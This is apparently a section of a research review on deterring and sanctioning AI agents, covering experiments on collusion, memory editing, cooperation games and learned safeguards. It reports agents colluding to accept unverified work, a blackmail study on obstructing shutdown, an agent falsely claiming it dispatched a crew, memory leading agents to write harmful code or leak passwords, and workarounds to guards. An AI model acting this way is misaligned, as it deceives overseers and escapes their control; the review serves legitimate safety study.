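### Deterred or only removed

Ye and Steinhardt measured incapacitation, specifically how accurately each mechanism removed violators. A removed agent never acts again, so nobody can see whether the sanction would have changed its behavior. An agent that breaks a norm once also counts as a violator for the whole run, so the main results would not show an improvement if it saw a rival removed and then behaved perfectly.

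What happened to banned agents could still deter those that remain. The marketing and fishing prompts warn that an agent may lose its account or its fishing rights for violations. Each round's prompt also lists the agents already banned, but not the reasons. Under immediate removal, when a ban was almost as likely to remove a good marketing agent as a bad one, an attentive agent would have learned little from the list about the risk of breaking a norm.

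The escalating penalty probably did not deter false reporting either. Agents get no direct feedback on whether a check confirmed their reports, and the only warning in the shared instructions is that a report may get its target banned. The falling score limits the damage a false reporter can do but gives it no reason to stop. An operator who also wanted deterrence could show each agent its score and explain what lowers it, though this could help bad agents game the system.

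Researchers could answer part of this from the existing transcripts by comparing how often the surviving agents broke norms before and after a ban, and checking whether any change depended on the banned agent having really broken one. Testing specific deterrence would require a sanction that agents return from, such as the temporary suspensions Ye and Steinhardt suggest for future work. But agents see only five rounds of history, so the episode that led to a suspension would soon drop out of their context.

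### Which tests these experiments can answer

The three tests of deterrence are whether an agent starts to hold back when a sanction is announced, whether it also avoids other ways of breaking the same rule, and whether it stops holding back when the sanction is lifted.

| Experiment | Begins with an announcement | Extends to other breaches | Ends with the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* | Yes, though a stated audit may also reduce the gain | Not tested | Partly, through runs with a stated probability of 0 |
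| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, for models instructed to maximise reward | Partly, since the list included several kinds of false report | Partly, by changing the audit rule |
| Teo | No, because the printed contribution prompts omit punishment | No | No |
| Ye and Steinhardt | No, because there is no comparison without a threat | Not tested | No |

The blackmail study comes closest to showing deterrence. It would be more informative if the prompt added that only outgoing email would be audited. An agent that then stopped blackmailing by email but found another way to obstruct its shutdown would have learned to avoid the audit rather than to follow the rule.

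The blackmail study and Zhang's single-choice experiment compared separate runs with different instructions. Neither withdrew a threat from an agent that had already read it. For a stateless agent, the two methods are nearly equivalent, because a threat withdrawn before the run looks the same as one never made. An agent with a record of the old threat could tell the difference, and might keep obeying the threat.

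## Experiments that lengthen, edit or erase an agent's memory

An agent might keep acting on a reward that has stopped, just as it might keep obeying a threat that has gone. To test this, an experimenter can save the agent's history as text, change one thing in it, and compare what the agent does with what it would have done without the change.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) applies this method to pairs of agents that had learned to break a rule together. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, written with Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation. It tests what happens to an established violation when the reward stops, when a penalty begins, and when the agents lose some or all of their memory.

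### A rule with only one permitted answer

The experiment uses a game that Shi and colleagues designed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. In every episode, each agent checks a different Python function against its specification and records whether the function has a bug. The agents then exchange evidence in two rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

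The rule requires an agent to base its verdict on the other agent's complete log, the record of every tool call that agent made. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message can hold only 200, so an agent never receives a complete log and the only verdict the rule permits is to reject. The reward doesn't depend on following the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the other's work is correct and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work is correct, so accepting usually earns more points. The instructions tell the agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule.

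Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept. "Collusive" is a strong word for trusting a plausible summary when nothing better can get through, and Cahyono describes the first step as a reasonable adaptation. But the breach is easy to identify, and pairs that never received any reward did not collude in any of the 150 episodes with each model.

For each of the three models, 15 pairs played with the reward until both agents had accepted in two episodes. This took an average of about six episodes for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and seven for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono then saved each pair's full history, including the messages, the reasons the agents gave for their verdicts, and the private reflections they wrote after each episode. Every later condition resumed the same 15 histories per model with one change and ran for three to five more episodes. A difference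 between conditions therefore cannot come from how the collusion began, although the models' outputs still varied at random.

### When the reward stops or a penalty starts

The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
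| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents kept colluding after the reward ended, even with a notice at the start of every episode that rewards had stopped and the verification protocol had not changed. One Gemini agent reasoned that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", noted that there were no more rewards, and accepted anyway. Pairs whose memory Cahyono wiped at the same point immediately went back to rejecting, so the agents' memory sustained the collusion that the reward had started.

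A similar lag could affect sanctions. If these models keep a habit after losing the reason for it, an agent that learned to leave the original files alone because of a sanction might keep doing so after the user lifted the sanction, out of remembered avoidance rather than deterrence.

In the penalty conditions, the agent lost 10 points each time it accepted the other agent's work without the complete log. This penalty was too small to make collusion unprofitable. If the work is correct, accepting it earns 10 points and loses 10, for a net of zero, and rejecting it also earns zero. In the notation of the deterrence condition, the penalty is certain and immediate, so the agent compares a gain of g = 10 with an equal loss of s = 10.

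The agent can seldom be sure that the other's work is correct. If it puts the probability at c, accepting earns 10c − 10 points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − c). Rejecting is therefore better by 20(1 − c), which is 2 points when c is 0.9. An agent that considered only its own verdict would have had a slight reason to reject.

However, the agents also earn points from each other's verdicts. With the penalty, each agent in a pair that always accepts gets 20c − 10 points per episode, and each agent in a pair that always rejects gets 20(1 − c). At c = 0.9, these come to 8 and 2 points. Mutual acceptance earns more whenever c is above 0.75, and if the work is certain to be correct, mutual rejection would earn more only with a penalty above 20 points. Cahyono reports that the bare penalty had no significant effect. That is true of a penalty this size, but one of 30 points might have worked.

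### Explained and unexplained penalties

In the unexplained condition, the agents saw only that their reward was lower than it should have been. An agent had to notice the shortfall and work out whether it came from testing the code, sending either of its two messages or giving its verdict. The audit message removed that difficulty by stating that the agent's acceptance had not been based on the complete log, that this broke the policy, and that the penalty was 10 points.

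For GPT-6-Luna, the message cut collusion from 66% to 19%, and its real effect may have been larger. An agent received the first message only after its first penalised acceptance, so the message could not affect the first of the four episodes. Cahyono's figures imply that 11 of the 15 pairs colluded in this condition, each exactly once. If they usually did so in the first episode, one explained sanction stopped most pairs from colluding for the rest of the run.

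The other two models responded much less. Nine of the 15 DeepSeek pairs and 12 of the 15 Gemini pairs colluded in every episode, even though each acceptance triggered another message naming the violation.

In all three models, adding the explanation reduced collusion more than the penalty alone had. With GPT-6-Luna, the penalty alone lowered collusion by 17 percentage points, and adding the explanation lowered it by another 47. The corresponding figures are 0 and 18 for DeepSeek, and 2 and 12 for Gemini. But every penalty was 10 points, so these results cannot show whether explaining a penalty matters more than its size. Size probably matters little until the agent knows what the penalty is for, because an agent that attributes the penalty to some other act has no reason to expect one for colluding.

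The message may also have worked because it repeated the rule, pointed out a breach and revealed that someone was checking. Cahyono did not run a control with the message but no penalty. The notice that the reward had stopped also said that the protocol was unchanged, and GPT-6-Luna still colluded in 56% of episodes after receiving it, but this is a much weaker reminder than being told of a specific breach. An experiment could separate these influences by testing penalties of 0, 10 and 30 points, each with and without the message.

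The effect of an explanation also varied by task. In a small pilot, five GPT-6-Luna pairs answered questions from a database instead of checking code. Both the notice and the audit message almost ended their collusion, which occurred in 1 of 25 episodes with the notice and 1 of 20 with the audit message. Pairs that received neither message and whose reward continued colluded in 11 of 20 episodes.

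A note telling the coding agent only that the session ended with a low rating would resemble the unexplained penalty. A note that mentions the deletion and the lost permission would be closer to the audit message, although the DeepSeek and Gemini results give little reason to expect that an agent would act on it.

### Deleting part of the memory

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but it also removed everything else they had learned. Cahyono therefore tried to remove only the part responsible for the collusion. In each case, after the reward had stopped without notice, Cahyono deleted one kind of record from both agents' transcripts.

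| Deleted record | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

Some collusion continued in eight of these nine cases. Deleting the private reflections had the least effect overall, although they are this experiment's closest equivalent to the lessons that many memory systems store. An operator who checked only those lessons could delete every bad one and still leave an agent that accepts unverified work, because the agent can draw the same conclusion again from the rest of its transcript.

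The results for Gemini suggest why partial deletion is unreliable. Five of its pairs had begun colluding by openly agreeing to accept each other's work. Without the old messages, those pairs still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for pairs that had drifted into collusion. The agents had probably restated the agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

In another pilot, Cahyono shortened GPT-6-Luna's memory instead of editing it. Five pairs whose reward had stopped kept only their most recent episodes. Pairs with a full history colluded in 72% of the first five episodes and 72% of the next five. Pairs that remembered five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the next five, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory. Pairs that remembered two episodes stopped colluding at once, even though those two included an episode in which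 both agents had accepted and collected the reward. GPT-6-Luna was evidently not just copying its latest verdicts, and colluding without a reward was not enough to sustain the habit. What an agent learns from a sanction might fade in the same way.

Erasing memory stopped collusion lastingly only where the reward was gone, because agents could otherwise learn to collude again. When Cahyono wiped both memories but left the reward in place, collusion returned in 12% of the next five episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 16% for Gemini and 79% for DeepSeek. All 15 DeepSeek pairs relearned it.

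### Raw records and written reflections

Reflections may matter more to an agent that has to learn from penalties than to one with an established habit. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists use to study how people learn from losses. The player draws repeatedly from four decks. Two pay $100 a draw but carry penalties that make them a bad choice in the long run, while the other two pay $50 a draw and leave the player ahead.

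One type of agent saw a plain list of its past draws, each with its reward and penalty. Another followed the Reflexion design and wrote itself a short strategy after reviewing its last three rounds. The table shows draws from good decks minus draws from bad ones in rounds 21 to 40, when the agents had some experience to use. It covers only runs in which the experimenters had not tried to induce an emotion.

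| Model | List of past penalties | Written reflections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.7 | 3.6 |

With the plain list, three of the four models still favoured the bad decks after 20 rounds of penalties, whereas all four favoured the good decks with reflections. Extra reasoning alone does not seem to explain the difference, because a third type of agent, which reasoned before each choice but wrote no lasting strategy, also scored below the reflecting agent in every model.

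The comparison is only suggestive. Ho and colleagues designed the study to test the effect of anger and did not test the difference between agent types. Each average comes from 18 runs that varied widely, and over all 40 rounds GPT-oss-20b did slightly better with the list. The penalties were also losses in a game within a single run, and no rule forbade the bad decks. Still, the result fits with the effect of the audit message on GPT-6-Luna. An agent with a list of losses has to work out what they mean at every choice, while an agent with a reflection can reuse its earlier conclusion, which helps only if that conclusion was right.

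### Replacing a partner or removing the cause

An operator who discovers that two agents are colluding might replace one of them. Cahyono tested this by wiping one agent's memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, no pair colluded again, because the wiped agent never accepted unverified work. But its partner still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

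With the reward still in place, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, with or without an experienced agent. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

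Removing one offender is a form of incapacitation, but here it left the habit in the other agent's memory. The newcomers still had some influence. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer that kept rejecting their work than with their old partner, although they no longer lost points for a rejection.

Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective change. Cahyono told the agents that the character limit was gone and complete logs could now get through, then planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. With her memory intact and no penalty, Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. This is good evidence that the agents were still willing to check, but weaker evidence that they had returned to the rule, because a complete log would tend to expose the fault, which was reason to reject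 the work even without the rule. A stricter test would give Alice correct work, withhold the log, and see whether she waited for it.

The colluding agents were also honest about what they had done. In a pilot with 10 GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. The agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but all 60 answers were truthful. An operator could have found the violation by asking, at least when the agent itself lost nothing by answering truthfully.

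All the main results come from code-checking tasks with full transcripts as memory, and results might differ with summaries or retrieved notes. Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within 10 episodes, and pairs that took longer might stop more easily. DeepSeek and Gemini were so close to 100% that smaller effects would not have shown up. With 15 histories per model, the experiment can detect a change as large as GPT-6-Luna's response to the audit message but could miss a modest response to the bare penalty.

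### Cooperation with no memory, a little and a lot

The operator in Cahyono's game wants the agents to stop going along with each other, but in many other settings an operator wants agents to cooperate. Memory helps with this because an agent that remembers being cheated can respond. Liu, Li and colleagues examined how much memory this takes in *The Memory Curse*, a preprint from May 2026. They tested seven open-weight models in four games, with each agent seeing between 0 and 80 past rounds. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

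The games have no separate punishment stage, so a player can retaliate only by ceasing to cooperate. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 200 points each and two who both defect get 100, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 300. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains 100 points at once. If the other player then defects for good, the first defector gets 100 points less in every later round than under continued cooperation. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, the expected number of later rounds is 99, so the expected loss is about 9,900 points.

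This threat depends on memory, because players who see no past rounds cannot respond to a defection. As theory predicts, agents with no history seldom cooperated. In the Trust Game, a two-player game with a similar conflict, cooperation without history ranged from 0.2% to 14.5%. In a three-player Public Goods Game, six of the seven models contributed in at most about 11% of cases.

Agents usually cooperated much more when they could see one or two past rounds, but cooperation often fell again when they could see many more. These examples show the cooperation rate by the number of visible past rounds.

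| Model and game | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation decays as the history grows. In 15 of those, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the history grew from 2 rounds to 80. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the Trust Game hardly changed. The remaining 10 count as "immune", but that label doesn't account for cooperation with no history, which was below 55% in nine of them.

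In 23 of the 28 combinations, agents that could see 80 rounds cooperated more than agents that could see none, though in a few cases the difference was about a point. A long memory often led to less cooperation than a short one, but seldom to less than no memory. People may show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which too long a memory reduced cooperation among human players.

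### How a record keeps retaliation going

The agents' outputs are partly random, so eventually one defects without much reason and the other retaliates. Agents that see only the last two rounds soon lose sight of these defections, but agents that see the last 80 have a growing record of defection in view and conclude that it will continue. In round 256 of one Trust Game, a Gemma agent with the long history noted that the other player always defected and saw no reason to change its own strategy.

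Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible. They kept the history at 80 rounds of the Trust Game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation rose from 7% to 97% with Llama-3.3-70B, from 2% to 88% with Llama-4-Scout and from 10% to 84% with Gemma. It rose less with GPT-OSS-20B (from 3% to 36%) and Mistral-7B (from 35% to 45%). Since the length had not changed, the content must have made the difference. Most of the models returned to defecting as the experimenters put more of the real rounds back.

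The same models also cooperated more with the invented history than when they saw only the last two rounds (84% versus 51% for Gemma). A long memory can therefore support cooperation if it records a good relationship. But an operator who gave an agent a falsely favourable record of a partner that had cheated would leave the agent open to exploitation.

Reasoning often made a bad record more damaging to cooperation. When Liu and colleagues told the models to give only their choice, without reasoning first, cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose in 17 of 28 combinations, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 7. The largest difference was in the Trust Game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of rounds with reasoning and in every round without it. In the Public Goods Game, however, Gemma's cooperation fell from 53% with reasoning to 0% without it. A bad record could also do harm without reasoning,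 as when GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 97% to 25% as its history grew.

The researchers then tried to change how a model reasons by training Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game that focused on future rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game. In games outside the training data, it rose from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, in which a player gains by claiming slightly less than an opponent.

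Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. But 98% of the examples that passed their filter for forward-looking reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate whatever happens. This matters for deterrence because an agent that always cooperates cannot deter its partner from cheating, whereas one that weighs the future should still respond to a partner that keeps cheating. The trained model played only against copies of itself, so the experiment cannot show which kind of agent it had become.

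Permanent retaliation is a poor deterrent for a similar reason. The threat of losing a partner's cooperation can deter a first defection, but once the partner defects in every round, the agent faces no further penalty for defecting and only lowers its payoff by cooperating. To keep deterring, a sanction has to end when the conduct improves. If a user revoked the coding agent's delete permission forever, the threat of losing that permission could no longer deter the agent. Restoring it after a month of good conduct would let the user threaten to revoke it again.

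### Shortening, wiping or correcting the record

Whether to erase an agent's memory depends on how the agent behaves without it, and the two main experiments support different kinds of forgetting. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memory worked because their starting behaviour was what the operator wanted and their history contained a violation that had been rewarded. In Liu and colleagues' games, agents without any history mostly defected, so a complete wipe would have removed the basis for cooperation along with the grudges.

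An agent that forgets can also be at a disadvantage if others remember. In one test, Liu and colleagues put a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw 2 past rounds into a Public Goods Game with two that saw 80. The forgetful agent contributed in 38% of rounds and its partners in 5%. Players who keep their point earn one more than those who contribute in the same round, so the forgetful agent earned about a third of a point less per round than its partners. In the Trust Game, the agent with the shorter memory also cooperated more than its partner in all five models tested. The effect on the whole group was less consistent, as Llama-4-Scout agents contributed more in mixed groups than when all three had short memories.

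A fixed window deletes entries by age, so it can remove a useful sanction along with a stale grudge. Choosing entries by content is more precise but harder to do well, as Cahyono's partial deletions show. It might be safer to leave the old entry in place and add a correction, such as "delete permission restored on 3 May after four weeks without a violation". Neither experiment tested this, and GPT-6-Luna's response to the notice that rewards had stopped suggests some agents will read a correction and carry on as before.

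Cahyono's method could also test whether a remembered sanction deters. An experimenter could save the histories of the GPT-6-Luna pairs that stopped colluding after the audit message and resume each one twice, once with a notice that audits had ended and once without it. If the pairs colluded again only when given the notice, the remembered sanction had been deterring them.

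## Experiments with agents that accumulate experience

Cahyono's agents played one game with one partner, but a working agent usually gets a different task each time and carries over what it stored in memory from earlier ones. Several research teams have found that such agents can become either safer or less safe as they accumulate experience. The direction seems to depend mainly on the criterion the system uses to decide which experiences to keep.

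### Safeguards that learn around a fixed model

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports large safety gains from a system that updates two safeguards around the acting model but never changes the model itself. One safeguard is a set of text files that the model reads as it works. The other is a guard, a small second model that labels events during the task, such as a proposed tool call, as safe or unsafe.

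The files hold general safety instructions, lessons from past tasks, procedures, limits on what the agent may do without authorisation, and advice on interpreting the guard's verdicts. They can change after every task:

1. The acting model attempts the task with the current files, while the guard checks events along the way.
2. The benchmark reports whether the outcome was unsafe and whether the agent completed the task.
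3. Another language model reads this feedback alongside the record of the task and looks for the cause of any failure.
4. That model adds or revises a lesson, or leaves the files alone if the evidence is too narrow.
5. The next task begins with the updated files.

In one example, a user asks the agent to deal with power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent notices that it cannot tell which of three grids the user means, but orders a maintenance crew to one of them and restores its power anyway. A status check then shows that no crew has gone out, but the agent still reports that it sent one. The two lessons saved to memory afterwards were to resolve this kind of ambiguity before changing critical infrastructure and to report what the check showed.

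The guard learns more slowly, through changes to its weights. Over the first 512 tasks, the system collects the guard's verdicts, each with its context and feedback on whether the event was unsafe, and then trains the guard on all of them. Because every verdict has its own reward, the system does not have to work out which of many events made a task go wrong.

The guard receives a reward of +0.5 for passing a safe event and −0.5 for flagging one. Cheng and colleagues list +1.0 for passing an unsafe event, but they say this mistake carries the larger penalty, so the intended value is presumably −1.0. They list no value for correctly flagging an unsafe event. If that reward were +1.0, the guard would do best to flag any event with more than a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. The penalty for false alarms discourages the guard from flagging everything, and another term in the training objective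 discourages it from drifting far from its original behaviour.

### What the learning added

The researchers ran the system through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the acting model. In 404 of them, the agent had to avoid causing harm while using its tools. The other 620 added an attack by a malicious tool meant to divert the agent from its job.

| Set-up | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
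|---|---|---|---|
| No safety module | 74.71% | 22.66% | 19.24% |
| Original guard only | 28.13% | 26.76% | 24.61% |
| Full set of safeguards, no updates | 28.42% | 43.75% | 39.55% |
| Text updates only | 17.97% | 75.20% | 67.19% |
| Text and guard updates | 14.01% | 76.08% | 70.02% |

Most of the safety improvement came from the initial safeguards, which cut unsafe outcomes by 46 percentage points before any learning. Learning cut them by another 14 points, about 10 of which came from the text updates. Training the guard could help only in the second half of the run, when it reduced unsafe outcomes by 7.81 points beyond the text updates.

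The benefit of the text updates grew as lessons accumulated. In the first 512 tasks, unsafe outcomes were about 8 points lower with text updates than with the static version. Based on the reported averages, the gap was about 13 points in the next 512. Learning also raised task completion from 43.75% to 76.08%, so the system did not become safer by refusing more work.

Cheng and colleagues then froze the files and the guard and tested the agent on 300 new tasks. It completed 81.33% of them, and 7.67% of outcomes were unsafe, compared with 74.67% for the unprotected model. On the 200 attack tasks, the agent with static safeguards had unsafe outcomes in 20% of cases and finished only 2% of the tasks. After learning, it finished 88% with no unsafe outcomes, so all the remaining unsafe outcomes came from the other 100 tasks.

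On the 100 tasks without an attacker, experience did not help. The static version had unsafe outcomes on 17% of the tasks and completed 73%, while the version that had learned had unsafe outcomes on 23% and completed 68%. Training the guard further on experience from all 1,024 tasks changed these rates to 17% and 72%. The six-task difference in unsafe outcomes could be chance, but in the original run, too, the untrained guard alone allowed slightly fewer unsafe outcomes on tasks of this kind than the full system did (24.07% versus 26.90%). Attacks may resemble one another more than careless mistakes do, which would make a lesson from one attack more likely to apply to the next.

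The acting model's weights did not change during the run. The system kept its lessons outside the model, in files and a guard. If the operator removed both, the agent would go back to being unsafe in about three-quarters of these tasks.

### A ban on storing workarounds

If the guard blocks an action and the agent completes the task by reaching the same result with a different tool, a memory system that looks for useful strategies could record the workaround as one. The instructions for the model that writes SafeCoEvo's lessons forbid any advice on getting past a safeguard, switching it off or hiding things from it.

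After a guard blocks an action, a lesson may recommend asking for authorisation, checking the recipient, or completing any safe part of the task. If later feedback shows that the guard was wrong, the lesson may record the conditions that make the action appropriate, but not how to get it past the guard. After an ordinary failure such as a timeout, the agent may instead learn to try another method.

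The ban is only an instruction to a language model, since the automatic check on each update covers its structure and not its meaning. Cheng and colleagues did not test a version without the ban, so how much it affected the results is unknown. Still, the ban addresses a real weakness in stored experience, because a successful workaround looks like any other useful discovery unless some part of the system treats the block as meaningful.

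### Learning from occasional corrections

SafeCoEvo receives a reliable verdict after every task, which few operators could supply. LiSA, which Kim and colleagues built to adapt a safety filter in response to users' complaints, needs much less feedback. The filter allows or refuses each request, and LiSA receives feedback only on the filter's mistakes.

The main experiments simulate ten days with 50 requests a day, and the filter's weights stay fixed throughout. Each evening, the system receives the cases the filter got wrong and the right answers. A larger model turns these into broad rules, such as one that permits sharing public information. Where similar cases have opposite answers, the system also writes narrower rules. For example, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need.

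A broad rule takes effect only when its confidence, calculated with the formula described earlier, is high enough. With the settings in these experiments, that takes about five confirmations if no report contradicts the rule, and about seven if one does. Narrow rules are exempt from this requirement, so a single serious report can take effect the next day, but only if the system already has a similar case with the opposite answer.

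The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, a score that reflects errors in both directions and equals 1 when every decision is right. These are the averages across three benchmarks, on requests the system had not learned from.

| Method | Accurate reports | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieval of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
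| Broad rules only, in the style of ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports were accurate, the narrow rules mattered most. Removing them lowered LiSA's score to 0.931, while removing the confidence requirement lowered it only to 0.959. When a fifth of the reports were reversed, the confidence requirement became much more important, and the score fell to 0.854 without it. An operator who punishes an agent because of unreliable complaints faces the same problem, since a mistaken lesson written as a broad rule can affect many later decisions.

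Every mistake gets reported in the simulation, which makes conditions more favorable than in real use. Real users would probably notice refusals that block their work more often than leaks. Their complaints would then push the filter towards permitting more, and the confidence formula would not correct this because it counts only reported mistakes.

### Memories of past success

Shao and colleagues studied agents that learn from doing their jobs well. One, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of software repairs three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The rate at which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

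Nobody had given this agent harmful examples or tried to corrupt its memory. Its strategies came from trying to repair software, and they may have encouraged it to treat every request as a job to finish. But the comparison was between an empty memory and a full one, so it cannot separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of placing a lot of text about coding in front of the request. A control with neutral text of the same length would help separate the two.

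The same study shows more directly how records of success can mislead an agent. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In the medical example, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance and breathing exercises, and the agent offered the same to someone who had been shot.

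Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or other people in more than 60% of cases by following a past success recorded in memory. None of the seven models tested did so without the memory, so the recorded histories caused the behaviour. Because the researchers designed these histories to mislead, the figure shows how easily such histories can steer an agent but not how often they arise.

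They also let the agent accumulate a history over 100 simulated customer-service conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its conduct stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it apparently concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This is a single illustrative run with only ten test requests, but it suggests that one rewarded violation can change later conduct abruptly. An operator who reviews the agent once a month could miss when that happens.

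Shao and colleagues reduced unsafe behavior by telling the agents that their memories were only for reference and that they must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its success rate at writing harmful programs fell to 13.1%. In the misleading-history cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both agents were still less cautious than they had been without memory.

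Instructing an agent to treat all its memories as mere references would also weaken the effect of remembered sanctions, because an agent that discounts the record of a good rating has no obvious reason to give full weight to the record of a revoked permission.

### Safety loss through self-training

Self-training changes a model's weights instead of its memory. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks in generated environments. After self-training, every model did worse on the safety benchmarks they gave it.

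When the self-training was repeated with two 7-billion-parameter models, safety, measured every 10 steps, declined gradually over 200 steps, whereas it had collapsed suddenly in the customer-service run. If this difference holds more generally, regular testing should catch damage from self-training early, but catching damage from memory calls for a check whenever an unusual record is stored.

After a computer-use agent trained on tasks chosen to match its abilities, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, and a disposition instilled by a past training penalty could disappear in the same way.

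The decline occurred even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering the data for dangerous content would not have prevented it. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. These experiments used fairly small or old models, and a developer who mixed safety examples into the self-training might do better.

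### The same requests with a longer memory

An agent may break more rules over time for reasons other than its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They did this once with memory and once without, and violations mounted in both runs. As the company approached collapse, the messages became more frequent and more sensitive, so even the agent without memory had more chances to disclose something it shouldn't.

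Agents with memory committed more violations than the memoryless agent when they worked through such a stream. To test whether the risk grows with the amount remembered, the researchers held the requests constant. They replayed part of a stream, froze the memory, and gave the agent 40 test requests without saving its answers. They repeated this with the same requests after each additional 200 interactions. They also ran the same model on each request with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could have come from what the agent retrieved.

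The streams came from the Enron mailboxes and two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. Most of the eight memory designs produced more violations as memory grew. In the invented offices, designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a design that kept only recent records stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Rates were lower at Enron, but the trend was the same.

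These percentages come from a stress test using requests that had caused at least one design to fail in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also counts violations that memory causes without subtracting those it prevents. An agent that learned useful cautions but also leaked old information would therefore look worse on this measure, even if the cautions prevented more harm than the leaks caused.

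The records were harmless in their original context but could cause problems when reused in another. For example, an office assistant might store notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and then use them in a reply to another diabetic patient. Summaries also caused problems by merging facts. One summary turned two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Shuffling the interactions left the upward trend largely in place, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order.

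Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran another test on OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms whose agents can access files and run commands on a user's computer. An agent first writes itself a note about a routine job, such as checking that a service is running. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes passwords. The researchers kept the note unchanged and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated, harmless developer conversations.

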